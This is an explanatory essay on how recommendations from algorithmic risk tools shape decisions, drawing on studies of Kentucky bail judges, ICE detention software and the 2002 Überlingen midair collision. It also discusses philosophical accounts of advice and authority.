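Albright's broader comparison uses a differences-in-differences design, with high-risk defendants as the control group. It takes the change in how judges treated low- and moderate-risk defendants and subtracts the change for high-risk defendants over the same period. If something else, such as crowded jails, had made judges more lenient that summer, it should have affected both groups, and the subtraction should have removed its effect.

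Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised that rate by about 15 percentage points, a relative increase of about 50%. The rate rose at every risk score from 0 to 13, including by 15 percentage points from 60% among defendants with a score of 0 and by 10 percentage points from 18% among those with a score of 13. Judges still set money bail for about half of the defendants whom the law recommended releasing without it.

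Albright finds no sign that the two groups were already diverging before the law, but the data cover less than three months of that period, which is a short time in which to detect a trend.

The narrower comparison includes only defendants near the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the person with 13 got a recommendation for release. Judges released defendants without money bail 12.7 percentage points more often when their scores were just below the cut-off than when they were just above it.

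The recommendation can't explain that whole gap. Officers also described defendants with 13 points as "moderate" risk and those with 14 as "high", and about 60% of defendants just above the cutoff had a prior felony conviction, compared with about 40% just below it. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one, a method Albright calls differences-in-discontinuities, leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate among defendants with 14 points.

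The broad comparison gives an effect of 10 points for defendants at the 13-point cut-off, while the narrow one gives about 6. Both indicate that the law made judges more lenient, but its exact effect on these marginal cases is uncertain.

### Separating the recommendation from the risk level

Both estimates could overstate the effect of the recommendation alone, because the law also required the call to include the risk level. To correct for this, Albright needed to know how often judges had used the levels before the law, but nobody had recorded that.

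The other cut-off, between low and moderate risk, can be used to estimate it. Defendants on either side of that line had no recommendation before the law, and both groups were recommended for release without money bail after it. A gap between them should therefore come from the words "low" and "moderate".

| Gap in release without money bail (percentage points) | Before the law | After the law | Change |
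|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points ("low") compared with 6 ("moderate") | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 13 points ("moderate") compared with 14 ("high") | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

The gap at the lower cut-off was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, when every judge was supposed to hear the level. The earlier gap was 80% as large, which implies that judges used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law, if judges who hadn't been using them respond to them in the same way as the others.

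The rest is algebra. Let *R* be the effect of the recommendation and *L* the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", both in percentage points. When the law took effect, the remaining 20% of cases gained the effect of the level as well, so

6.2 = *R* + 0.2*L*.

Before the law, the level affected 80% of cases, and the gap at the upper cut-off was 6.5 points, some of which may have come from the difference in felony convictions. The level's effect, *L*, is therefore at most 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points. The recommendation's effect, *R*, is 6.2 points if *L* is zero and 4.6 points if *L* is 8.1. Compared with the 16% baseline, the recommendation alone therefore increased release without money bail by 30–40% for marginal cases.

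The lower figure depends heavily on the 80%. If judges had used the levels in only 60% of cases, the minimum for *R* would be 1.9 points by the same algebra, and at about 51% it would be zero. The 80% is an estimate from the short period before the law, and Albright's range doesn't include the uncertainty in that estimate.

Another check doesn't depend on the 80% figure. Albright picked out defendants who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no points, about 7% of cases. They have no criminal history to discuss, so a judge hardly needs an officer to say that they are low risk. Judges had been releasing 66% of them without money bail, and the law raised that rate by about 15 percentage points. This is the strongest evidence that the recommendation had an effect beyond the information it gave judges. The debate over the reform may still have made judges more lenient toward people accused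 of minor offenses in particular, and the comparison with high-risk defendants would not remove that effect.

Albright's explanation is that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the legislature recommended it.

The levels mattered too. At the lower cut-off, hearing "low" instead of "moderate" made a difference of 9.9 points, more than Albright attributes to the recommendation at the upper cut-off. The two figures are about different defendants, so they don't prove that labels generally influence judges more than recommendations do. But within the moderate level, judges were about equally lenient toward people who scored 6 and people who scored 13, perhaps because they heard the same word for both.

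An older natural experiment by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which Albright describes, isolates the effect of a recommendation by using cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended under sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected the sentences judges imposed. The errors contained no information about the offender, although a judge who didn't notice an error may have thought it did.

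### Earlier drafts of the Kentucky study

The figures above come from the April 2025 version of Albright's paper. The increase for marginal cases was 50% in the March 2024 draft and 40% in the November 2024 draft. McKay used the 50% figure in January 2025. By December 2025, a journal had asked Albright for revisions, so the numbers may change again.

Even within the newest version, the 50% is for all low- and moderate-risk defendants, while the 30–40% is for those near the upper cut-off, so they are not the same estimate before and after correction. The uncorrected figure for defendants near the cut-off was about 40%, so allowing for judges who hadn't used the levels reduces the effect by at most about a quarter.

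The March 2024 draft also reported that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score. The main reason was that judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. The April 2025 version leaves this analysis out.

### How many more people left jail

A defendant with money bail can go home by paying, so a change in bail rulings doesn't always produce an equal change in the jail population. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky rose only from 63% to 67% after risk assessment became mandatory. If judges had followed the recommendation every time, it would have risen by 37 percentage points.

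Suppose that, out of 100 such defendants, 15 more were released without money bail but only 4 more left jail. Then about 11 of the 15 would probably have paid bail and gone home anyway. This estimate is rough because the two numbers come from separate analyses, and judges may also have become harsher with other defendants. The 11 would still have been better off, since they kept their money and may have gone home sooner.

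Kentucky has also used a decision in place of a recommendation. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) studied a program that automatically released people arrested for low-level offenses, without bail. Total hours in detention fell by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The program covered a different group from the 2011 law, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from taking the choice away from judges.

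### Immigration authorities remove "release"

When ICE arrests someone, an officer decides whether to detain the person until their immigration court hearing or release them, sometimes on bond. The officer is supposed to consider flight risk and danger, as a bail judge does. Since the early 2010s, ICE has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment, which involves up to 178 questions. Despite its name, the tool makes recommendations. Until 2017, it could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor.

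On June 5, 2017, ICE changed the software so that it could no longer recommend release. The new version also referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. As a result, it recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, tested for a sudden change in officers' decisions on that date. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. The suddenness matters because immigration enforcement was becoming harsher anyway. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, for example, describes officers in the New York City area detaining low-risk immigrants across the board. A gradual trend would not produce a sharp drop in June, but a new instruction to officers on the same day could.

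In Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, an ICE spokesman confirmed that the agency had removed the tool's option to recommend release but said that deportation officers always made the final decision. Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release people, but virtually none of its recommendations to detain them.

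Hausman contrasts this with two groups of judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. Stevenson and Doleac studied judges whose tool recommended for or against diversion, an alternative to prison. The Kentucky figure here is an estimate from Albright's results.

| Who made the decision | Overrides of lenient recommendations | Overrides of harsh recommendations |
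|---|---|---|
| ICE officers before June 2017 | Well over half | Almost none |
| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | 12% | 54% |
| Judges deciding on diversion | 57% | 27% |
| Kentucky judges after June 2011 | About half | The tool made none |

The imbalance at ICE helps explain how removing the recommendation to release, which officers usually rejected, could halve the number of releases. For example, the old tool might have recommended release for 12 people out of 100, and officers might have agreed in 5 of those cases. If the new tool recommends detaining the same 12, and officers almost never override a recommendation to detain, those 5 people would be detained instead.

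An override rate is a poor measure of deference. Vice reports that ICE officers overrode the tool in nearly 22% of cases in its first year, and that the rate fell to 7.6% after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014. The rate could have fallen because officers began to defer more, or because ICE adjusted the tool to recommend what they were going to do anyway.

The 2017 change is better evidence of deference because officers' decisions changed along with the tool's recommendations. From June 2017, the tool recommended detention for more than 90% of people, so a "detain" recommendation gave officers much less information about each person than it had before. Officers who valued the recommendation as evidence should then have relied on it less, but officers overrode it only slightly more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the recommendation,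 which offset part of the increase in overrides.

Hausman suggests that the hierarchy at ICE may have given the recommendation extra weight, since officers answer to supervisors, whereas judges are independent. The dataset has no demographic information, so it can't show whether the change affected some groups more than others.

### Why the immigration case can't isolate the recommendation

ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores along with its recommendations, and Hausman cannot measure how much each contributed to the fall in releases.

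The drop in referrals is another possible cause. A referral sent the case to a supervisor without a recommendation to detain or release. Because the new software referred fewer cases, some people whom supervisors would have released may have stayed in detention.

Separating these causes would have required ICE to change the scores, the recommendations and the referrals at different times or in different offices.

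For someone in detention, it may not matter which part of the software was responsible. Hausman concludes more broadly that ICE changed its policy by changing its software, and that the public should be able to see such changes as it would any other policy change. Evans and Koulish (2020), the first researchers to obtain the tool's algorithm, go further in *Manipulating Risk*, arguing that its recommendations followed enforcement policy rather than risk and that the language of risk made punishment look scientific. An officer who read "detain" could easily have mistaken a decision about how many people to detain for a finding about the person.

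### Would more deference be better?

Kentucky's recommendation led to more lenient bail, and ICE's change led to more detention. Whether either was an improvement depends partly on how one weighs detention against misconduct. Angelova and colleagues ask whether a judge who is going to release a certain share of defendants chooses the right ones, a narrower question that can be answered with data.

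The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A new-arrest score of 6 led to a recommendation to detain, and about 16% of cases received one. The report also contained details that the algorithm didn't use, such as a description of the charges and signs of mental illness. Judges usually decided based on this report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they could override the recommendation for any reason.

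The judges did pay attention to the tool. When the new-arrest score went from 5 to 6, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points. That drop combines the effect of a worse score with the effect of the recommendation, as the gap at Kentucky's upper cut-off did.

Angelova and colleagues evaluate overrides by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 out of 100 people, the algorithm also releases 80, choosing those with the lowest scores. This avoids penalizing judges just for being more lenient than the tool's designers. A judge does worse than the algorithm only if more of the people the judge released miss court or are rearrested than of those the algorithm would have released.

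Nobody knows how the people in jail would have behaved if the judge had released them. The researchers get around this by using the court's rotating shifts, which assign defendants to judges almost at random, so different judges see similar groups of people. Some judges release nearly everyone whose score is below a certain level. Their cases show roughly how often that group gets into trouble, including the people a stricter judge would have detained. Where no judge releases nearly everyone, the researchers extrapolate from the pattern across judges.

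At the same release rate, defendants' misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society.

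The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk.

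The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated cases. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they released fewer people after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Their release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points at its lowest. The better judges showed no such pattern.

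For most of these judges, then, more deference would have meant less misconduct without more detention. This supports deferring to the tool's ranking of defendants, but not to its cut-off. A judge could accept every score and still release more or fewer people than the tool recommends, and the comparison would not count that as an error. The changes in Kentucky and at ICE mainly affected how many people officials released, which this research holds fixed. The research gives no reason to think that ICE officers were right to follow their tool, especially if Evans and Koulish are correct that its recommendations didn't track risk.

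Judges can also defer more to a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that bail judges facing a competitive partisan election were much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. These judges seem to have followed the tool more closely because the public was watching.

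A court might want to limit overrides by the worse judges while leaving the best ones free to use what they know. Angelova and colleagues can estimate what share of judges outperform the algorithm, but their estimates for most individual judges are too imprecise to tell whether a particular judge does.

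## Why a recommendation moves people who already know the score

Suppose a judge reads that a defendant has a 22% chance of missing court or being arrested again, and knows that the court's software recommends release whenever the risk is below 25%. The judge learns nothing new about the defendant from the message "release recommended", because the judge could have predicted it from the risk and the cut-off. A judge who cares only about how the defendant will behave and how bad each outcome would be should make the same ruling with or without the message.

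Kentucky's judges already seem to have been using the risk level in most cases before June 2011, yet the new recommendation made them much more lenient. One explanation is that a recommendation changes what a judge stands to lose from a mistake, even if the judge's beliefs about the defendant stay the same.

### Albright's two theories

The judges in Albright's model care only about their reputations, and they have a reason to be strict because the public can see only one kind of mistake. A ruling looks wrong if the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out whether a defendant who couldn't pay bail would have stayed out of trouble. McKay points out that lenders are in a similar position, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

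Albright then adds a recommendation to the model in two ways. In what could be called the prediction theory, the recommendation can affect only the judge's estimate of the chance of misconduct. Since Kentucky's judges already had the risk level, this theory predicts no change in their rulings. In the cost theory, the recommendation reduces the damage to the judge's reputation when a released defendant commits misconduct, because the judge can point out that the legislature advised the release. This theory predicts more releases without money bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants, but no change among high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing.

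Rulings in Kentucky changed as the cost theory predicts, but any other theory in which people tend to follow recommendations would predict the same change. The data are strong evidence against the prediction theory, but much less clear evidence that blame is the reason.

### The same 22% with less blame

A simple example shows how blame could change a ruling. Assume that money bail always leads to detention, and that the judge loses 1 unit by detaining someone and 5 by making a visible mistake. If *p* is the chance of misconduct, the judge's expected loss from releasing the defendant is 5*p*. That is less than 1 when *p* is below 20%, so the judge releases only defendants below that risk. Releasing the defendant with the 22% risk would mean an expected loss of 1.1, so the judge detains him.

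Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and this lowers the judge's loss from a visible mistake from 5 to 4. The cut-off rises to 1/4, or 25%. The expected loss from releasing the same man is now 0.88, which is less than 1, so the judge releases him while still believing his risk is 22%. If only half of the defendants with money bail stayed in jail, both cut-offs would be half as high, at 10% and 12.5%, but the recommendation would still raise the cut-off by a quarter.

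The change affects only people whose risk falls between the old cut-off and the new one. A defendant with a 10% risk would have gone home anyway, and one with a 40% risk stays in jail. Kentucky's recommendation had a large effect even on defendants with no points. Some of them could still fall between the cut-offs, because judges probably differ in how much they fear blame, and they hear details on the phone that the score leaves out. Before the law, judges set money bail for about 40% of the people with no points, so many of these cases must have been above some judge's cut-off.

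The example also works in reverse. If a tool recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant anyway, a mistake may look worse than it would have without the advice. If the weight the judge gives that mistake rises from 5 to 10, the cut-off falls to 10%, and the judge detains people with risks between 10% and 20% who would otherwise have gone free.

Albright offers some evidence that officials think this way, but calls it anecdotal. Judges in New York City told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later killed someone, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. The New York judges were describing a legal requirement and the Milwaukee complaint concerned an assessment, so neither example is quite about a recommendation.

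### When going against the advice is costly

In Albright's theory, a recommendation makes advice easier to follow, while in McLaughlin and Spiess's *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, it makes advice harder to depart from. In their model, a judge and the court that designs the tool agree about how bad each kind of mistake is, but the judge faces an extra penalty for a mistake that went against the recommendation.

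Let *W* be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and *M* the cost of releasing someone who goes on to misbehave. Unlike in the blame example, detention costs nothing here if it prevented misconduct. Detaining a defendant therefore costs (1 − *p*)*W* on average and releasing him costs *pM*. With no recommendation, the judge releases him when *pM* is less than (1 − *p*)*W*, which is the same as

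*p* < *W*/(*W* + *M*).

If *W* is 1 and *M* is 4, the cut-off is again 20%.

Let *b* be the extra penalty when a judge ignores a recommendation to detain and the release goes wrong. The total penalty for a bad release is then *M* + *b*, so the cut-off falls to *W*/(*W* + *M* + *b*). With *b* at 5, it falls from 20% to 10%. Let *a* be the extra penalty when a judge ignores a recommendation to release and detains someone who would have behaved well. The cut-off then rises to (*W* + *a*)/(*W* + *M* + *a*), which is 33% when *a* is 1.

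McLaughlin and Spiess call the result over-adherence. Suppose the tool recommends detention, but the judge has talked to the defendant and, taking everything into account, puts his risk at 15%. The court's expected loss would be 0.15 × 4, or 0.60, from releasing him and 0.85 × 1, or 0.85, from detaining him, so the court would want him released. With the penalty, the judge's expected loss from releasing him is 0.15 × 9, or 1.35, so the judge detains him despite what the conversation revealed, and the court is worse off by 0.25 on average.

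As the penalties grow, judges need to be more certain before they depart from the advice. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger penalties never reduce the court's losses and often increase them. They also show that a recommendation can be worse than no algorithm, for example when the judge knows far more than the tool but is too worried about the penalty to act on that knowledge. They conclude that the court shouldn't add an explicit recommendation if the judge can already see the score, because the recommendation can only distort the decision. They suggest that tools could also withhold advice in borderline cases. Withholding the score deprives judges of information, but even that can help if they would otherwise treat the score as an implied recommendation.

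The advice against adding a recommendation assumes that the judge and the court agree about *W* and *M*. Albright's judges don't agree with the legislature, since they care only about their reputations. A recommendation that moves a judge's cut-off from 20% to 25% corrects a bias if the legislature's cut-off is 25%, but introduces a distortion if it is 20%. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that recommendations may improve decisions when the two sides already disagree.

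They give two possible sources for the penalties. One is institutional. A bad outcome may lead to an audit, a lawsuit or a public outcry, and the decision is harder to defend if it went against advice. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. If the judge treats the recommended action as the reference point, doing worse than the recommendation feels like a loss and doing better feels like a gain. If losses count twice as much as gains, the cut-off in the example rises to 33% when the tool recommends release and falls to 11% when it recommends detention.

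The institutional version doesn't easily explain what happened in Kentucky. McLaughlin and Spiess note that officials probably face little scrutiny for being too cautious, since nobody sees how a detained person would have behaved. That makes *a* close to zero, so a recommendation to release barely changes the cut-off. Yet judges in Kentucky did respond to recommendations of leniency. Their response makes more sense if a recommendation also reduces the blame for following it, as Albright assumes. McLaughlin and Spiess mention that a doctor may feel more justified in taking a risk when the algorithm agrees, but their equations don't include this effect. Loss aversion could also explain the response, and it would apply even if nobody were watching the judge.

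### How judges use scores for protection

Court records don't show the fears behind judges' rulings. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) reports on interviews with 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large American criminal courts. Esthappan also observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

Fear of blame came up often. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision today that might put them in the paper tomorrow. Some used risk scores to protect themselves from blame. A judge Esthappan calls Hall said he sometimes cited the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want", such as setting a bond when the victim wanted the defendant locked up. Judges opened most of the hearings Esthappan observed by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions.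 When a score was inconvenient, they said "despite" the score and gave a brief reason for ignoring it.

These interviews support part of the liability account, because they show that judges worry about blame and that some believe a tool can deflect it. They don't show that the tool changed any rulings. Hall might have set the same bond without a score and found another way to explain it to the victim. Esthappan acknowledges that the interviews don't systematically capture the tool's effects on release.

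They also raise a problem for Albright's explanation. Hall was protecting himself with a score. If a low score is enough protection, Kentucky's judges already had that protection before June 2011, because they could have cited a defendant's risk level. The recommendation must then have added something, plausibly the legislature's name. "State law recommends releasing him" probably shifts more blame than "he scored low". Albright told McKay that some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature, but the Kentucky records can't show how much more protection a law gives than a score.

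Protection is also useful only to a judge who wants to follow the tool's suggestion. Esthappan found that judges faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score implied, and argues that they used scores selectively to justify strict conditions. One judge interrupted a public defender who was citing a low score and ordered detention because the case involved a high-capacity ammunition magazine. A recommendation to release would have protected this judge from blame for a ruling she thought was wrong. That may be one reason Kentucky's judges still set money bail for about half the defendants covered by the recommendation.

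Other judges gave reasons that had little to do with blame. One said he turned straight to the score when he had no time to read the file. Another advised colleagues to heed the assessment when they were inclined to release someone, because the data behind it made it "more accurate than your gut".

### Other reasons to follow a recommendation

The table compares liability with four rival explanations. They can all be true at once, even of the same judge.

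| Explanation | Why the judge follows the recommendation | What should strengthen the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Others will blame the judge less if the case goes wrong | Publicity, or an approaching election |
| Default | The recommended action feels like the normal course | A preselected option that takes effect unless the judge acts |
| Saved effort | Agreeing takes less thought or paperwork | Heavy caseloads, difficult cases and long override forms |
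| Policy signal | The judge wants to do what the legislature or employer wants | A recommendation from someone the judge answers to |
| Inferred expertise | The judge assumes that whoever chose the cut-off knew more | Vague risk levels and inexperienced judges |

Strictly, a default is what happens if a person does nothing. Kentucky's law didn't create one, since the judge had to announce a ruling on every call. But the recommendation may have become a default in a looser sense, as the option that judges compared others against. This is the loss-aversion version of McLaughlin and Spiess's model, and the Kentucky data can't rule it out.

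Saved effort is a less convincing explanation for Kentucky. Overriding the recommendation took only a few words, so judges saved little by agreeing with it. The recommendation also had a large effect on people facing only misdemeanor charges with no risk factors, whose cases required little thought. In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, doctors were no faster with recommendations than without them. This is only weak evidence against saved effort, because the recommendations appeared after the doctors had heard the whole case, when little effort was left to save.

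Effort may matter more where the override rule is demanding. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a variant of their model with a fixed penalty for each departure from the recommendation, whether or not it is a mistake. If the penalty is 0.25 and the other numbers stay the same, a recommendation to release raises the cut-off from 20% to 25%. This could look like a response to blame, but a fixed penalty can deter even a judge who is certain of being right, while a penalty only for mistakes doesn't. An official facing a long form might therefore follow advice that they know is wrong.

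The effect of a policy signal is harder to separate from that of liability, because Kentucky's legislature both advised judges and protected them. Some judges may have released more people because elected lawmakers wanted them to, regardless of who would take the blame. Rulings for high-risk defendants barely changed, which suggests that judges weren't just responding to a general call for leniency but doesn't show why they complied with the specific request.

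The recommendation may have given judges new information, because they could infer that it reflected expertise. Kentucky's judges heard "moderate" without a probability, so they may not have known whether it meant 10% or 30%. A recommendation to release moderate-risk defendants suggests that whoever set the threshold considered them safe enough. A judge who had assumed that "moderate" meant dangerous could reasonably have become less worried, and a change in rulings would then be consistent with the prediction theory.

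Judges became more lenient even toward misdemeanor defendants with no risk factors, who were obviously low-risk. This is again Albright's best evidence against the idea that judges mainly learned something about defendants. But they might have learned something about bail. For example, a judge could have taken the law as a sign that experts doubt whether money bail brings people back to court. That belief would affect even obviously low-risk cases, so this check wouldn't detect it.

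Doctors' comments show how closely trust in an AI's expertise and fear of blame can be connected. A surgical resident told Mastrianni and colleagues they might be afraid to go against an AI because they would assume it "was trained on the best standard", even though they had no idea how accurate it was. Other participants worried that ignoring a recommendation could lead to legal trouble or make colleagues distrust them. Comparing junior and senior doctors wouldn't settle which motive matters more, because inferred expertise and McLaughlin and Spiess's account both predict that juniors will defer more. In that account, penalties have the most influence on people who are unsure of the answer.

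### Telling the explanations apart

The liability account fits the Kentucky data, but Albright had no measure of how much blame judges expected before or after the law, and writes only that the results are "consistent with" reduced liability. In another version of the abstract, on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright makes the broader claim that the results fit recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", without mentioning liability. The data support this wording better, since a default, a policy signal or a tedious form could have the same effect.

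Some of the best support for the liability account comes from outside Kentucky. Judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain more often just before the vote, and it is hard to see why a tool would seem more expert or save more effort then. But bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city studied by Angelova and colleagues overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, even though releasing someone against such advice should expose a judge to the most blame. They might have released even more people without the advice, so this doesn't refute the account. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy found no support for the expected pattern of public blame in two survey experiments, but the liability account requires only that judges expect that pattern.

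A court could test the account by changing who sees the recommendation. It could randomly choose half of its judges to receive recommendations that also go into the public record, and give the other half the same recommendations in confidence. Judges can't answer critics by pointing to advice they aren't allowed to mention, so if liability is the main reason for compliance, the confidential recommendations should have much less effect. Judges who trust the tool, want to save time or want to carry out the legislature's policy would follow the recommendations either way.

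Other changes would isolate the rival explanations. If judges received exact probabilities along with the cut-off, they would not have to infer what "moderate" means. Varying the length of the override form would show how much effort matters, especially if the court also recorded how long each decision took. A policy signal should still influence judges if the legislature announces its preferred cut-off once and the software never repeats it, although judges could also cite the announcement to protect themselves.

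A tool's designer can make progress without knowing which explanation is right. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, consider only what a person would do given each possible recommendation or no recommendation. They assume that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the action it names, but make no assumption about why people comply. They tested the approach in an online experiment where each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice selectively, when they are unsure. Participants who used it outperformed both unaided people and the best algorithm working alone.

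Compliance measured in one setting may not carry over to another, depending on why people complied. If a court stopped publishing its recommendations, judges who had followed them for protection would presumably go back to their old cut-offs, while judges who had followed them out of trust would not.

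## When advice carries the force of an order

A judge who follows "release recommended" because the tool seems accurate is taking advice, but following it because the legislature wants the defendant released is closer to obeying an order.

An organization can keep the word "recommended" and still get employees to treat the advice almost as if it were an order, depending on what happens to those who disagree. Sometimes it should do this. Pilots, for example, must obey a cockpit message officially called an "advisory", and there are strong reasons for that. Those reasons apply much less well to tools that advise on deportation, job training or nursing care.

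### Counsel and command

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes complained that people confuse counsel with command because both use the imperative. "Do this" can be either, and listeners have to work out which from who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. Someone giving a command expects obedience for no reason except their own will, while someone giving counsel offers reasons that concern the listener's good.

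Hobbes argues that people who have agreed to obey can have a duty to follow commands, but that nobody can have a duty to follow counsel, because whoever ignores it bears the harm. If that person promises to follow it, however, "then is the counsel turned into the nature of a command". An employee whose performance review depends on following a tool's advice has made roughly this promise, however the tool is labeled.

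Hobbes also describes commands that sound like advice. A father or an army leader who has to order hard work may put the order "in the tune and phrase of counsel", which Hobbes thought humane. The soldiers presumably knew they had to obey. A gentle label is more troubling when it misleads outsiders. For example, a patient may hear that a tool only guides the staff and not know that the staff can't easily depart from it.

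His argument about harm doesn't work for officials. When a judge ignores good advice, the person who suffers is usually the defendant or a future victim. So courts, unlike private advisers, have a reason to make advice binding on judges. Whether a tool's output is suitable for this remains an open question.

### The expert and the office

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), philosophers distinguish theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe you are ill, while a speed limit of 55 mph is a reason to drive no faster, even if you are sure 60 would be safe. Most theorists say a reason to act on practical authority comes from who issued the directive, whatever its merits.

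The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". On his account, a legitimate directive replaces some of a person's own reasons. It is a reason to do what it says and a reason not to act on certain other considerations, even good ones. This exclusion has limits, so a manager's instruction may rule out the objection that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the work is dangerous.

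A judge might read "release recommended" and then have a worrying conversation with the defendant. If the recommendation is expert advice, the judge weighs it against the conversation and may decide against release. If it is a directive in Raz's sense, the judge has to set the conversation aside unless the rule makes an exception. Raz thinks directives should be based on reasons that already apply to the people they bind, so a judge who weighed the directive alongside those reasons would be counting them twice.

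Raz's test for authority is whether people would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by treating someone's directives as binding than by deciding for themselves. He adds the condition, which the philosopher Mark McBride quotes, that the matter must be one on which it is "better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself". Choosing a present for a parent might fail this condition, even if a friend would choose a better one.

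Under the test, any tool that is accurate enough seems to have authority. For example, most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues would have done better at the same release rate if they had let the algorithm choose whom to release.

Stephen Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's test gives the wrong kind of reason for authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. A client who ignores the adviser may be foolish but doesn't have to answer to the adviser for it, and the adviser has no standing to demand compliance. Raz replies that a person can have a duty to follow directives even if no one has a right to their obedience. He could also say that the adviser's instructions are conditional, because clients are free to care about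 things other than money.

Darwall's objection is hard to escape for software, whether or not it holds for human advisers. A program's accuracy can make it sensible for a judge to defer to it, but can't make the judge answerable to it. A judge who has to account for an override answers to the court or the legislature, whose authority comes from its office. An organization that makes a recommendation binding puts its own authority behind the tool, and the tool's track record is only part of the case for doing that. Another part is the ability to coordinate people, which Raz considers a major source of legitimate authority, perhaps the main one.

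### An "advisory" that pilots must obey

Large airliners carry an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS or TCAS II). It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon each will reach its closest point. Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004) explains that at high altitude the system issues a "traffic advisory" when another aircraft is 48 seconds from that point. This advisory is an assessment. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not maneuver.

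At 35 seconds the system issues a "resolution advisory" that names an action, typically a voice saying "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The timing allows the crew five seconds to respond. If both aircraft have the system, the first unit to detect the danger transmits its chosen direction to the other, which then selects the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule based on their radio addresses makes one of them reverse.

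Until late 2003, international rules left it unclear whether "advisory" meant what it said.

On the night of July 1, 2002, a DHL cargo Boeing 757 and a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 carrying passengers to Barcelona were flying at about 36,000 feet on routes that crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling both planes, using two screens and two radio frequencies while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had shut down his conflict alarm and his main telephone line. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him by phone.

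The collision avoidance systems on both aircraft issued traffic advisories at 23:34:42. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. They started down, but their system instructed them to climb. According to a reconstruction in an appendix to the accident report by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, one crew member said "It says 'climb'" and another said "He is guiding us down". The controller repeated his instruction and they kept descending. The Boeing crew also descended, as their own system instructed.

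The aircraft collided at 23:35:32, fifty seconds after the first alert. All 71 people aboard died, according to the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

FlightGlobal reported that each crew had followed its own country's procedures. European procedures gave the resolution advisory priority over the controller's instructions, while Russian procedures gave the controller priority. The international rules allowed both, because under one clause nothing in the procedures should stop pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict.

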